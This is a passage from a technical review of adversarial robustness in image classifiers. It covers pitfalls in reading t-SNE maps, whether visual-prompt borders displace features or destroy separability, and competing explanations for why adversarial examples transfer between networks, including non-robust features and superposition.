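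The plots use t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding), which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). It takes n feature vectors x₁, …, xₙ, each with perhaps thousands of entries, and searches for positions y₁, …, yₙ in the plane that keep nearby vectors close together.

It begins by turning distances into probabilities. For each point i, every other point j gets the probability

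p(j|i) = exp(−‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xₖ − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

where k runs over all points except i. Near points get most of the probability, and σᵢ sets how quickly it falls off with distance.

The user sets the σᵢ indirectly by picking a single number called the perplexity. The program then adjusts each σᵢ until 2 to the power of the entropy of p(·|i), in bits, equals that number. If a point's probability were spread evenly over 30 others, its perplexity would be 30, so the setting is roughly the effective number of neighbours per point. Typical values lie between 5 and 50. Points in sparse regions get a larger σᵢ than points in dense regions.

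The program then averages the two directions, Pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, and defines a counterpart for the positions in the plane:

Qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹,

with the sum over all pairs k ≠ l. This function falls off more slowly than the one for the original space, which leaves more room on the map for points that are only moderately far apart. Finally, gradient descent moves the points in the plane to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far Q is from P:

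KL(P‖Q) = Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ).

A pair adds a lot to this sum if P is large and Q is small, which happens when the map separates two neighbours. Drawing two distant points too close together adds much less. The class labels are used only to colour the dots after they have been placed.

### Sizes, distances and density

A t-SNE map therefore preserves neighbourhoods but loses most other structure. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran the method on simple artificial data whose true structure they knew. Because t-SNE adapts σᵢ to the local density, two clusters came out about the same size even though one was ten times as spread out as the other. Three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another, looked equally spaced at low perplexities and correctly spaced at a perplexity of 50. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities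 they tried gave the right spacing. At a perplexity of 2, 500 points of pure noise in 100 dimensions formed convincing clumps.

These warnings are a decade old and many researchers still ignore them. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 visual-analytics papers, 75 of which used t-SNE. Drawing on earlier evaluations, they rate t-SNE as suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but unsuitable for judging the density of clusters, the distances between them, or how separable labelled classes are. However, they say it shows well how "mixed" classes are, which gives some support to Zhang and colleagues' use of it. Almost none of the reviewed papers reported their settings, and the caption and discussion of the CIFAR-10 plots don't give the perplexity either.

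*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), which covers biology, chemistry, physics and business, warns that researchers use such maps to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore data, in ways that can produce spurious interpretations. The plots of bordered images were used for confirmation, since the drop in accuracy was already known and the maps were used to explain it.

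Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that even when a t-SNE map has crisp clusters, we can infer almost nothing from it about how strong the clusters in the data are. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance between different points multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the formula for p(j|i) by exp(−C/2σᵢ²). This factor cancels, so the probabilities and the map stay the same.

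Suppose all squared distances are 1 within a cluster and 9 between two clusters. Bergam and colleagues measure separation with the silhouette score, (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a point's average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other one. The score here is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to 31.64 and 31.76 and lowers the score to 0.004, yet the two data sets can't be distinguished by their t-SNE maps. So the tidy groups in plots of clean images don't establish that the features were well separated before the border was added.

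### Mixed maps of separable data

The plots of bordered images raise the opposite question, whether a map without clear groups implies features without clear groups. A theorem about t-SNE supports this inference only weakly. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that t-SNE will display clusters if they are roughly spherical and far enough apart, so if a map shows no clusters, the data probably fail these conditions. But clustered data can fail them too. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked seven data sets with known clusters, and none met the conditions.

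Yang and colleagues also found five real data sets whose neighbour probabilities contain obvious clusters that t-SNE does not show. One has 58,000 space shuttle records in seven classes. On the three smallest sets, they varied the perplexity from 10 to 150 and tried better optimisers, but the clusters still did not appear. Another method did show the clusters, yet its maps scored worse on the divergence that t-SNE minimises, so the problem lies in the objective itself and more careful tuning would not have helped.

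Bergam and colleagues deliberately made clusters mix on a t-SNE map. They drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters cleanly. Then they added one point at the overall mean. In so many dimensions, points in the same cluster are almost as far from each other as from points in the other cluster, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of them and the two groups on the map merged. In a similar test on the feature vectors of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, adding 220 artificial points could halve the articles' silhouette score on the map, although their own feature vectors hadn't changed.

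By contrast, when the team added 1,100 distant outliers to the same articles, the map absorbed them and the topics stayed distinct. This result fits poorly with Jeon and colleagues' favourable rating of t-SNE for finding outliers, which rests largely on a user study. A border could therefore move the features of some images far from the rest and leave little trace on the map.

### Displacement and loss of separability

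As an example of displacement, suppose a network computes a single feature, which is −1 for every cat and +1 for every dog, and labels an image "dog" whenever the feature is above 0. Adding a border to every image raises its feature by 3. Cats are now at +2 and dogs at +4, so the network labels every image "dog", and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50% if there are equal numbers of cats and dogs. Moving the threshold to 3 would restore every correct answer, because the two classes are still as far apart as before. For the same reason, a t-SNE map of the bordered images shows the same two groups as a map of the clean ones.

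The border could instead cause a loss of separability. If it replaced each image's feature with −1 or +1 at random, accuracy would also fall to 50%, but no new threshold could help, because the feature would no longer depend on which animal the image shows.

A map can also show mixing when neither kind of damage has occurred. Suppose the network has 100 other features that it doesn't use, and that these are constant on clean images but vary at random, with a standard deviation of 1, on bordered ones. The average squared distance between two bordered images is then about 200 if they show the same animal and 204 if they don't, but individual squared distances have a standard deviation of about 28. Each image's nearest neighbours are therefore nearly random, and the animals look mixed on the map. The network still classifies every image correctly because it uses only the first feature.

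The table compares the three cases, assuming a spread of 0.1 in the first feature within each class and 1,000 images per class. Accuracies are percentages, and the nearest-neighbour figure in the third row is a rough estimate.

| What the border does | Average squared change | Old threshold | New linear readout | Nearest neighbour | t-SNE map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | two groups |
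| Adds 3 to the feature | 9 | 50 | 100 | 100 | two groups |
| Adds variation to 100 ignored features | 100 | 100 | about 100 | about 65 | mostly mixed |
| Redraws the feature from a random class | 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | mixed |

Feature Consistency Alignment, the remedy that penalises squared feature change, acts on the second column of the table. It therefore measures how far features move rather than the mixing shown in the plots, and the change it penalises least is the only one that destroys information. It can still work against all three kinds of change, since features that hardly move can neither cross a threshold nor blend with another class. For that reason, we can't tell from its success which kind the border caused.

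Features that are only displaced at one layer can also become indistinguishable at the next. Many networks contain layers that replace negative numbers with 0. Clean features of −1 and +1 leave such a layer as 0 and 1, which are still distinct. If a perturbation shifts them by −3, to −4 and −2, both leave as 0. Finding where the damage occurs therefore requires measuring the features at each layer.

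### Measures that would settle it

The most direct test would be to train a linear probe on clean features and apply it to bordered ones, then train a second probe on bordered features and test it on fresh bordered images. If the first probe fails on bordered features and the second does as well as the first did on clean images, the border displaced the features. If both fail, the features lost at least their linear separability. The second probe must be tested on fresh images because BLIP-2's Q-Former outputs 24,576 numbers per image, and a linear probe trained on fewer images than that can usually fit any labels, even random ones.

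Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the share of images whose closest neighbour among other bordered images belongs to the same class. It can detect classes that are distinct but too curved for a linear probe to separate. It is also the measure closest to what a t-SNE map shows, but it avoids the distortion caused by squeezing thousands of dimensions into two. Its weakness is that variation in irrelevant features can swamp the relevant ones, as in the third row of the table.

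The ratio of between-class to within-class variance is cheaper, because it needs no training. With μ_c for the mean of class c, n_c for its size and μ for the overall mean, it is

Σ_c n_c ‖μ_c − μ‖² / Σ_c Σ_{i in c} ‖xᵢ − μ_c‖².

The Calinski–Harabasz index, one of the measures for which Bergam and colleagues prove their results, is this ratio corrected for the numbers of points and classes. A uniform shift doesn't change the ratio. But in the example with 100 ignored features, the ratio falls from 100 to about 0.01 even though the network makes no errors, so a low value needs to be confirmed with a probe.

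A simple identity would also show how much of the border's effect could be mixing at all. Let Δ be the change in one image's features and Δ̄ the average change over all images. Then

average ‖Δ‖² = ‖Δ̄‖² + average ‖Δ − Δ̄‖².

The first term on the right is the same shift for every image, so only the remainder can mix anything at that layer. Each border in the experiments is the same for all images, which makes a large common shift plausible. But the pictures also shrink and interact with the border inside the encoder, so finding the proportions requires measuring them.

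Zhang and colleagues' main experiments include neither probes nor these ratios, but their accuracy figures allow a partial test. MiniGPT-4 appears to use the same frozen encoder as BLIVA, and its later layers classify bordered images better than clean ones. The encoder's output must therefore still contain class information that BLIVA's later layers fail to use fully.

How to interpret the plots therefore depends on whether the dots represent the encoder's output or the Q-Former's. If they represent the encoder's, the same mixing would appear for MiniGPT-4, so it could not explain the harm. If they represent the Q-Former's, the mixing may reflect a real loss of separability in InstructBLIP and BLIVA that did not occur in MiniGPT-4. A third set of plots, for MiniGPT-4, would have been a useful control. Training a new probe on the output of BLIVA's Q-Former would be a better test than any of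 these plots.

### When the perturbation drowns out the image

A fixed pattern might also do harm by overwhelming the picture. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), Zhang, Benz and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the visual prompts, looked for this effect in universal perturbations. They computed logits, the scores a classifier gives each label before converting them to probabilities, for an image a, a perturbation b and their sum c = a + b. They then checked whether the logit vector of the sum, L_c, correlated more strongly with L_a or L_b.

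To check the method, they added together 1,000 pairs of photographs and gave the sums to VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. In 445 cases the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those, that photograph was the one whose output correlated more strongly with the output for the sum. When they added moderate Gaussian noise to an image instead, the output for the image (L_a) and the output for the sum (L_c) still had a correlation of 0.91. With a universal perturbation that aimed at the label "sea lion", L_c correlated strongly with the output for the perturbation, and its correlation with L_a was close to 0. They conclude that such perturbations contain features of their own and that "images behave like noise to them".

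The effect was weaker for an untargeted universal perturbation and absent for perturbations made for a single image. With single-image perturbations, the network mislabeled the image, but the logits still resembled the image's more than the perturbation's.

Some further evidence came from training perturbations on different images. If the images are only background, the choice should hardly matter, and GoogLeNet gave the chosen label to between 59% and 60% of test images whether the perturbation was trained on ImageNet or on any of three unrelated photo collections. Perturbations trained on white images or Gaussian noise worked less well, so real photographs contribute something that noise doesn't.

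Logits can keep the image's information even when the correlation is near 0. Suppose the perturbation adds a fixed vector s to every image's logits, where s is unrelated to L_a and its entries have ten times the standard deviation. The correlation between L_a and L_c is then 1/√(1 + 10²), or about 0.1, and the network gives nearly every image the same label. Subtracting s would recover every original answer, so this is displacement again, in the last layer. One could test for it by subtracting the average logits of all perturbed images from each image's logits and measuring how well the remainder predicts the class.

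In their main paper, Zhang, Benz and colleagues show this dominance only on VGG-19, the network for which they made the perturbations. For other networks they report how often a perturbation caused errors and how often it produced the chosen label. These are the percentages for the "sea lion" perturbation made on VGG-19:

| Network | Misclassified | Labelled "sea lion" |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (source) | 92.5 | 75.6 |
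| VGG-16 | 83.4 | 44.5 |
| AlexNet | 53.7 | 0.02 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.8 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-152 | 35.4 | 0.01 |

As defined, the middle column would include images that a network gets wrong without any perturbation, so the damage to the last three is smaller than it looks. VGG-16, nearly the same design as VGG-19, often gave the chosen label, "sea lion". The other three almost never did, so the pattern didn't work as a sea lion feature in those networks.

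The pattern may still have dominated those networks' predictions, but as a feature of something else. Most of the errors would then fall on a few labels, whereas a pattern that merely disturbed the images would spread them over many. Error rates alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but counting how often each wrong label appears could.

The same count would be informative for visual prompts. If a border completely dominated BLIVA on CIFAR-10, BLIVA would give the same answer for every picture and score about 10%, far below its actual accuracy. On house numbers, BLIVA and VisualGLM both scored below 30% with the border from MiniGPT-4, which is low enough that the border could be pushing most pictures towards one or two digits.

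## Do separately trained networks learn the same fragile features?

The "sea lion" pattern made on VGG-19 often worked on VGG-16 but almost never on three other networks. Perhaps VGG-16, unlike the other three, had learned the features that the pattern triggers. But it isn't obvious why networks with different random starting weights should share features so fragile that a faint pattern can trigger them. One answer is that the fragile features are in the training data, so any network can learn them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) made the best-known case for this view.

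### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Their definitions concern a task with two labels, y = −1 and y = +1. A feature is any function f from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ > 0, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over images, so f(x) tends to have the same sign as the label. For some γ > 0, it is *γ-robustly useful* if it remains useful when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image:

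E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A *useful, non-robust feature* passes the first test for some ρ but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It predicts the label on clean images, but an attacker can reverse that relationship.

An invented example shows how a feature can be both accurate and fragile. Suppose an image has a label y, which is −1 or +1, and one pixel that equals y 85% of the time and −y otherwise, so its usefulness is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. Each of 10,000 other pixels equals 0.03y plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of these pixels predicts the label only weakly, but their sum averages 300y with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label on 99.9% of images.

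If an attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.1, a tenth of the noise, the usefulness of the single pixel falls only from 0.7 to 0.6. But the sum shifts by 1,000, from about 300y to about −700y, so its sign is wrong on practically every image. With the sum scaled to variance 1, its usefulness falls from 0.95 to −2.2.

Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a network trained on these images would rely mostly on the sum. A second network trained on a fresh sample would do the same, so a perturbation that reverses the sum for one would reverse it for the other. Goodfellow and colleagues had already argued that networks trained for the same task share harmful directions. Ilyas and colleagues add that networks share these directions because they carry real information about the label.

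Models trained on the same data can still learn different features. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved that adversarial examples transfer between simple models when the data meets certain conditions, but they also found cases where the examples don't transfer. They modified images of handwritten digits with an artefact that followed the exclusive-or rule, which a linear model can't learn but a quadratic one can. They could then make adversarial examples for each model that didn't fool the other.

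### Training on wrong labels

If a perturbation towards "cat" contains real cat features, a network should be able to learn about cats from it. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image with a targeted attack so that an ordinary trained network gave it a wrong label. They stored the image with that wrong label, so a picture that people would still see as a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on clean images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, or a root-mean-square change of about 2.3 on the 0–255 scale.

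In one version, they drew each wrong label at random. In the other, they gave every image of a class the same wrong label. These are the new networks' accuracies on clean test images, in percent:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

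Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The result with fixed labels is more striking, despite its lower accuracy. In that training set, the visible shapes in a dog image predict the label "cat", so a network that learned only those shapes would classify clean dogs as cats and score about 0%. The network scored 43.7%, so it must also have learned the faint patterns and relied on them, even though the visible shapes also predicted the training labels.

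To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-label images made with a ResNet-50. They also measured how often adversarial examples made on the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of each architecture. The attacks transferred more often to architectures that had learned better from the fixed-label images. Five architectures is a small sample, and a general similarity to ResNet-50 could produce the same trend, but we should expect this trend if transfer depends on learning the same fragile features.

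Two replies offered other explanations for the relabelling result. A perturbation towards "cat" might faintly strengthen ordinary, visible cat features, and a new network could learn from those. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that this leakage could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label version. The fixed-label version is less open to this objection because the strong visible features there all favour the wrong answer.

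Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unperturbed images that were all mislabelled, and it still generalised to the original test set. He regards the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. So a network can recover useful knowledge from very indirect evidence. But this doesn't explain the random-label result, because Ilyas and colleagues picked those labels without regard to the image, so only the perturbation could link an image to its label.

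### Perturbations with nothing to learn

A network may also have weaknesses that are nobody else's. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to find perturbations that exploit only these. He trained a source model f and ten further networks f₁, …, f₁₀ of the same architecture, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. Then he minimised

L(f(x′), t) + average over i of L(fᵢ(x′), y).

The first term pushes the source model towards the wrong label t, and the second keeps the other ten at the correct label y. He tested the results on a newly trained ResNet-18 and repeated the relabelling experiment, with each class's label shifted to the next. These are the percentages for perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 2.5:

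| | Ordinary targeted attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Source model gives the chosen label | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| New network gives the chosen label | 82.5 | 1.7 |
| After relabelled training: correct on clean images | 33.2 | 2.8 |
| After relabelled training: gives the shifted label on clean images | 27.3 | 70.8 |

With a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, the chosen label transferred in 52.1% of cases for the ordinary attack and 0.8% for Nakkiran's.

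The last two rows show what a network learned from each training set. The network trained on ordinary perturbations learned partly that cat patterns mean "cat" and partly that dog shapes mean "cat". The network trained on Nakkiran's perturbations learned almost only that dog shapes mean "cat", so it scored well below the 10% expected from guessing. Nakkiran concluded that the standard attack finds features of the data, but that "bugs are abundant as well".

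In a comment published with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that his result strengthens the link between useful features and transfer, since the perturbations that didn't transfer were also the ones from which a new network couldn't learn. The new data point fell on the trend line from their five architectures. The failure to transfer and the failure to teach a new network are not quite independent evidence, because both could result from removing everything the ten helper networks had in common. The result is still informative, because perturbations harmless to those ten networks were also harmless to one that wasn't used to make them.

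Nakkiran also criticised the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature f, one can define another function that equals f on every natural image but changes sign a tiny step away from the image. Every data set therefore has non-robust features under the formal definition, so their existence explains nothing about a particular data set.

His second example has no fragile directions in any ordinary sense. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its prediction on almost every test image under perturbations of 0.01 per pixel. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The fragility came from fitting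 the label noise, so the data account can't fully explain adversarial examples, though it is better supported as an explanation of why some of them transfer.

### Same mistakes and different mistakes

If a perturbation adds cat features to a dog image, a target model that uses those features should classify the image as a cat, as the source model does. The low targeted transfer rates that Liu and colleagues found, 0% to 4%, fit this prediction poorly. Nakkiran's rate of 82.5% fits it well, but he used ten classes instead of 1,000, and his source and target models had the same architecture.

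In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) therefore recorded which wrong label the target model gives. They counted only images that both networks classify correctly when clean and whose perturbed versions fool the source model. The target model can give the perturbed image the correct label ("unfooled"), the source model's wrong label ("same mistake") or some other wrong label ("different mistake"). For a targeted attack, a same mistake means that the intended effect transferred, while a different mistake means that the perturbation caused an error other than the intended one.

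They ran one targeted attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with ResNet-18 as the source and VGG-16 as the target. Of the 4,586 images that fooled ResNet-18, 85% did not fool VGG-16, 9% caused the same mistake and 5% caused a different one. Of VGG-16's errors, 63% matched ResNet-18's, compared with about one in nine if VGG-16 had picked its wrong labels at random. The perturbations therefore contained something that both networks associate with the chosen class, but usually too little to fool VGG-16.

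Across target models, the rate of same mistakes had a correlation above 0.99 with the overall error rate. For untargeted attacks, this can be explained without shared fragile features, because networks confuse similar classes such as cats and dogs for many reasons, and an attack usually pushes an image toward the nearest wrong class. Attacks with randomly chosen target labels are a better test. On photographs of 100 aircraft types, these attacks produced more same mistakes than the about 1% of errors that would match by chance, but fewer than untargeted attacks did.

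Even two networks with the same architecture and starting weights made different mistakes in about 20% of cases under a one-step targeted attack on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. With larger perturbations, the two networks made the same mistake more often, but they made different mistakes no less often.

Waseda and colleagues suggest that a perturbed image can contain fragile features of two classes at once, say dog and frog, and that one network relies more on the first and the other on the second. To test this, they made perturbations that drove ResNet-18 towards one random label and VGG-16 towards another. They labelled the images in two ways, once with each network's wrong label, and trained new networks on both sets. The figures are accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 images, in percent:

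| Labels in the training set | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong label given by ResNet-18 | 51.3 | 53.9 |
| The wrong label given by VGG-16 | 10.2 | 71.0 |

Three of the four new networks learned a good deal, so the same images contained features of both classes. The fourth network's accuracy of 10.2% is no better than guessing. Perhaps its training run failed, or a ResNet-18 can't easily learn the features that VGG-16 uses. When both attacked networks were ResNet-18s with the same starting weights, all four accuracies lay between 50% and 59%.

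The experiment shows that perturbations designed to cause different mistakes can do so in this way. It doesn't establish that ordinary attacks cause different mistakes for the same reason, and Waseda and colleagues don't rule out other mechanisms.

### Fragile features under other kinds of training

All the networks discussed so far learned from labelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether the fragile features would also be useful to networks that learn without labels. They tested contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar feature vectors to altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, in which it learns to fill in missing patches; and diffusion, in which it learns to remove added noise.

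The training images came from another construction by Ilyas and colleagues, which starts from an unrelated image and changes it until a classifier's last-layer features match those of a target image. With an ordinary classifier, the new image looks much like the unrelated one and contains mainly non-robust features of the target, while an adversarially trained classifier produces an image with mainly robust features.

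Li and colleagues trained a network on these images by each of four methods, including ordinary supervised training, and added a linear readout. They then divided its accuracy on clean images by the accuracy after training on ordinary images, so a score of 1 means the constructed images worked as well as real ones. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. With supervised training alone, as in the original study, the scores were almost the same (0.85 for robust features and 0.82 for non-robust ones). On Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, non-robust features scored 0.65 with supervised training and 0.14 with diffusion.

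They conclude that such features are shortcuts that suit one way of training. The reverse test supports this conclusion. A contrastive network trained on fragile features extracted from another contrastive network reached 60.0%, while a supervised network trained on the same images reached only 18.7%. Attacks also transferred well between three supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive network that were both ResNets.

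Part of the failure to transfer between training methods came from the attack's objective rather than from the features the network had learned. On CIFAR-10, attacks that maximised the full contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which pushed the feature vector as far as possible from its clean value, lowered it to 33.2%, and an attack on the classification loss itself lowered it to less than 1%.

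The title claims more than the experiments show. By the definition above, a pattern is useful if it predicts the label, whether or not a contrastive network learns it. Contrastive training alters colours and crops images, which may well destroy faint patterns, and a network trained to reconstruct pixels gains little by reproducing them. But the results do correct the data account in one respect. To learn the same fragile features, networks need training tasks that reward similar features, as well as the same images.

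### More features than dimensions

So far, fragility has come from the data or from overfitting. It can also come from the way a network stores its features. Suppose a layer has d dimensions and represents M features, each with a strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M.

If M is greater than d, the directions can't all be at right angles. The network then stores its features in *superposition*, and they overlap. A later layer that reads feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ gets

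vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ).

The sum on the right is interference from the other features.

Suppose a network represents three features as unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is cos 120° = −0.5, so increasing one feature's strength by 1 lowers the readouts of the other two by 0.5 each. An image with only feature 1, at strength 1, has readouts of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Adding features 2 and 3 at strength 0.5 each lowers the readout of feature 1 to 0.5, although the strength of feature 1 hasn't changed. If all three features have strength 1, they cancel completely, and the image has the same representation as one with none of them.

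Networks can tolerate overlap between features because most features are absent from most images, so few interfere at once. But an attacker can produce combinations of features that natural images don't contain. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small artificial networks become more vulnerable to attack as they store more features per dimension. It also said that superposition could arguably predict transfer, but was tentative about how much superposition explains in practice.

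Whether interference changes an answer depends on how the features are arranged. If the three-feature network only has to name the strongest feature, it is always right, because each readout is 1.5aⱼ minus half the sum of all the strengths. A network with four features in a plane, arranged as two opposite pairs at right angles, can name the wrong one.

Suppose the features have strengths 0.6, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the correct answer is 1, and the perturbation adds 0.2 to feature 3. Feature 1 is still the strongest. The table shows four networks that differ only in how they arrange the features.

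| Network | Opposite pairs | Clean readouts | Perturbed readouts | Answer after perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 1–3, 2–4 | 0.6, 0.5, −0.6, −0.5 | 0.4, 0.5, −0.4, −0.5 | 2 |
| Source arrangement, rotated | 1–3, 2–4 | 0.6, 0.5, −0.6, −0.5 | 0.4, 0.5, −0.4, −0.5 | 2 |
| Second arrangement | 1–2, 3–4 | 0.1, −0.1, 0, 0 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.2, −0.2 | 3 |
| Third arrangement | 1–4, 2–3 | 0.6, 0.5, −0.5, −0.6 | 0.6, 0.3, −0.3, −0.6 | 1 |

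One perturbation causes the same mistake, a different mistake or no mistake, depending only on which features overlap. In the third arrangement, it increases the correct answer's lead from 0.1 to 0.3, even though it makes the source model wrong. A visual prompt can similarly help one model and harm another.

### Synthetic tests of interference

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues studied this mechanism on the same kind of task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026). Each input contains evidence for k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. A linear layer W_e compresses the input into m < k dimensions, and a second linear layer with weights w₁, …, w_k computes a score for each class. Because the labeling rule is known, they could check that a perturbation changed the network's answer but not the correct label.

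They derived the best perturbation of a given length for moving the network from class j to class k:

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j).

The best attack changes each input in proportion to its overlap with the difference between the two class directions. In the four-feature source model, the best attack towards answer 2 raises features 2 and 3 and lowers features 1 and 4, all by the same amount. A change of 0.03 to each is enough to switch the model's answer to 2, even though feature 1 is still the strongest at 0.57, compared with 0.53 for the next strongest.

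Perturbations found by an iterated gradient attack had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with this prediction for six classes in two dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a cosine similarity of about 0. The agreement is largely expected, because the attack follows gradients and, in a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores. The formula is useful mainly because it expresses this gradient in terms of overlapping features.

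Removing the overlap is a stronger test. When m equalled k, the network learned class directions at right angles to one another, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. With m fixed, adding classes made the networks steadily less robust. When the team forced one class direction to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between other classes did not affect that class's inputs.

Researchers tested transfer by training networks from different random starting weights and varying how the features for different classes were correlated in the data. Networks tend to represent features that often occur together in directions that limit interference between them, so stronger correlations leave fewer ways to arrange the features. When the features were independent, the arrangements differed from network to network and 5% of attacks transferred. When features were correlated in pairs,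 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a circle, the networks learned almost identical arrangements and 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues also proved that rotating all the feature directions together leaves the best attack unchanged, as in the second row of the four-feature table. Two networks can therefore have quite different numbers in their feature vectors and still share every weakness if the angles between features are the same in both.

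Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and robustness in both directions. Their networks compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstructed them. When the features were made rarer, the networks stored more of them per dimension and generally became more vulnerable. Vulnerability dropped for a while when the features were arranged in opposite pairs, perhaps because each then overlaps with only one other. Conversely, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary networks as in the robust ones.

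### Interference in image classifiers

For real images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They compared two profiles of each successful attack. One was how far the perturbation pushed each class's score, to a first approximation. The other was how far each class direction overlaps with the difference between the wrong and the correct class direction. They left out those two classes, which would have inflated the match. These are the average correlations:

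| Dimensions per class | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

The trend agrees with the theory, but part of it follows from the networks' design. Each class score is a projection of the same narrow feature vector, so any push towards one class must also move the scores of the classes that overlap with it. With only two dimensions, the scores can hardly move any other way. The narrowest CIFAR-10 network was also much less accurate than the one with ten dimensions (58.7% against 89.3%).

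The correlation of 0.16 matters more for ordinary networks. The widest CIFAR-10 network still had adversarial examples, but overlap between its class directions explained little about them. The mechanism can also affect wide networks. Without any narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions the network used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

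The evidence on transfer from images is indirect. Networks trained from different starting weights arranged their classes alike, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 between their patterns of overlap, and similar classes such as cat and dog lay close together. In the synthetic task, attacks transferred when networks arranged their features alike. But the main experiments on images measured how similar the arrangements were, not how often attacks transferred between networks.

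Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study earlier layers of ResNet-18. These networks are trained to reconstruct a layer's output from a few active units out of a much larger set, where each unit ideally represents one feature. The autoencoders reconstructed the layer outputs of robust networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, an iterated attack increased the average number of active units from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack left it almost unchanged at 128.

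Both results are consistent with superposition, but they could have other explanations. A perturbed image gives the autoencoder inputs unlike those it was trained on, and the autoencoder may need more units to describe them for that reason alone. And if adversarial training makes a network ignore non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, the network has fewer features to store and should be easier to reconstruct. We therefore can't tell from the lower reconstruction error whether the network became robust by separating its features or by dropping the fragile ones.

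### Separating the two accounts

On both accounts, networks share weaknesses because they learn similar things from similar data, and transfer should fail when they learn differently. Both also leave room for other causes. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

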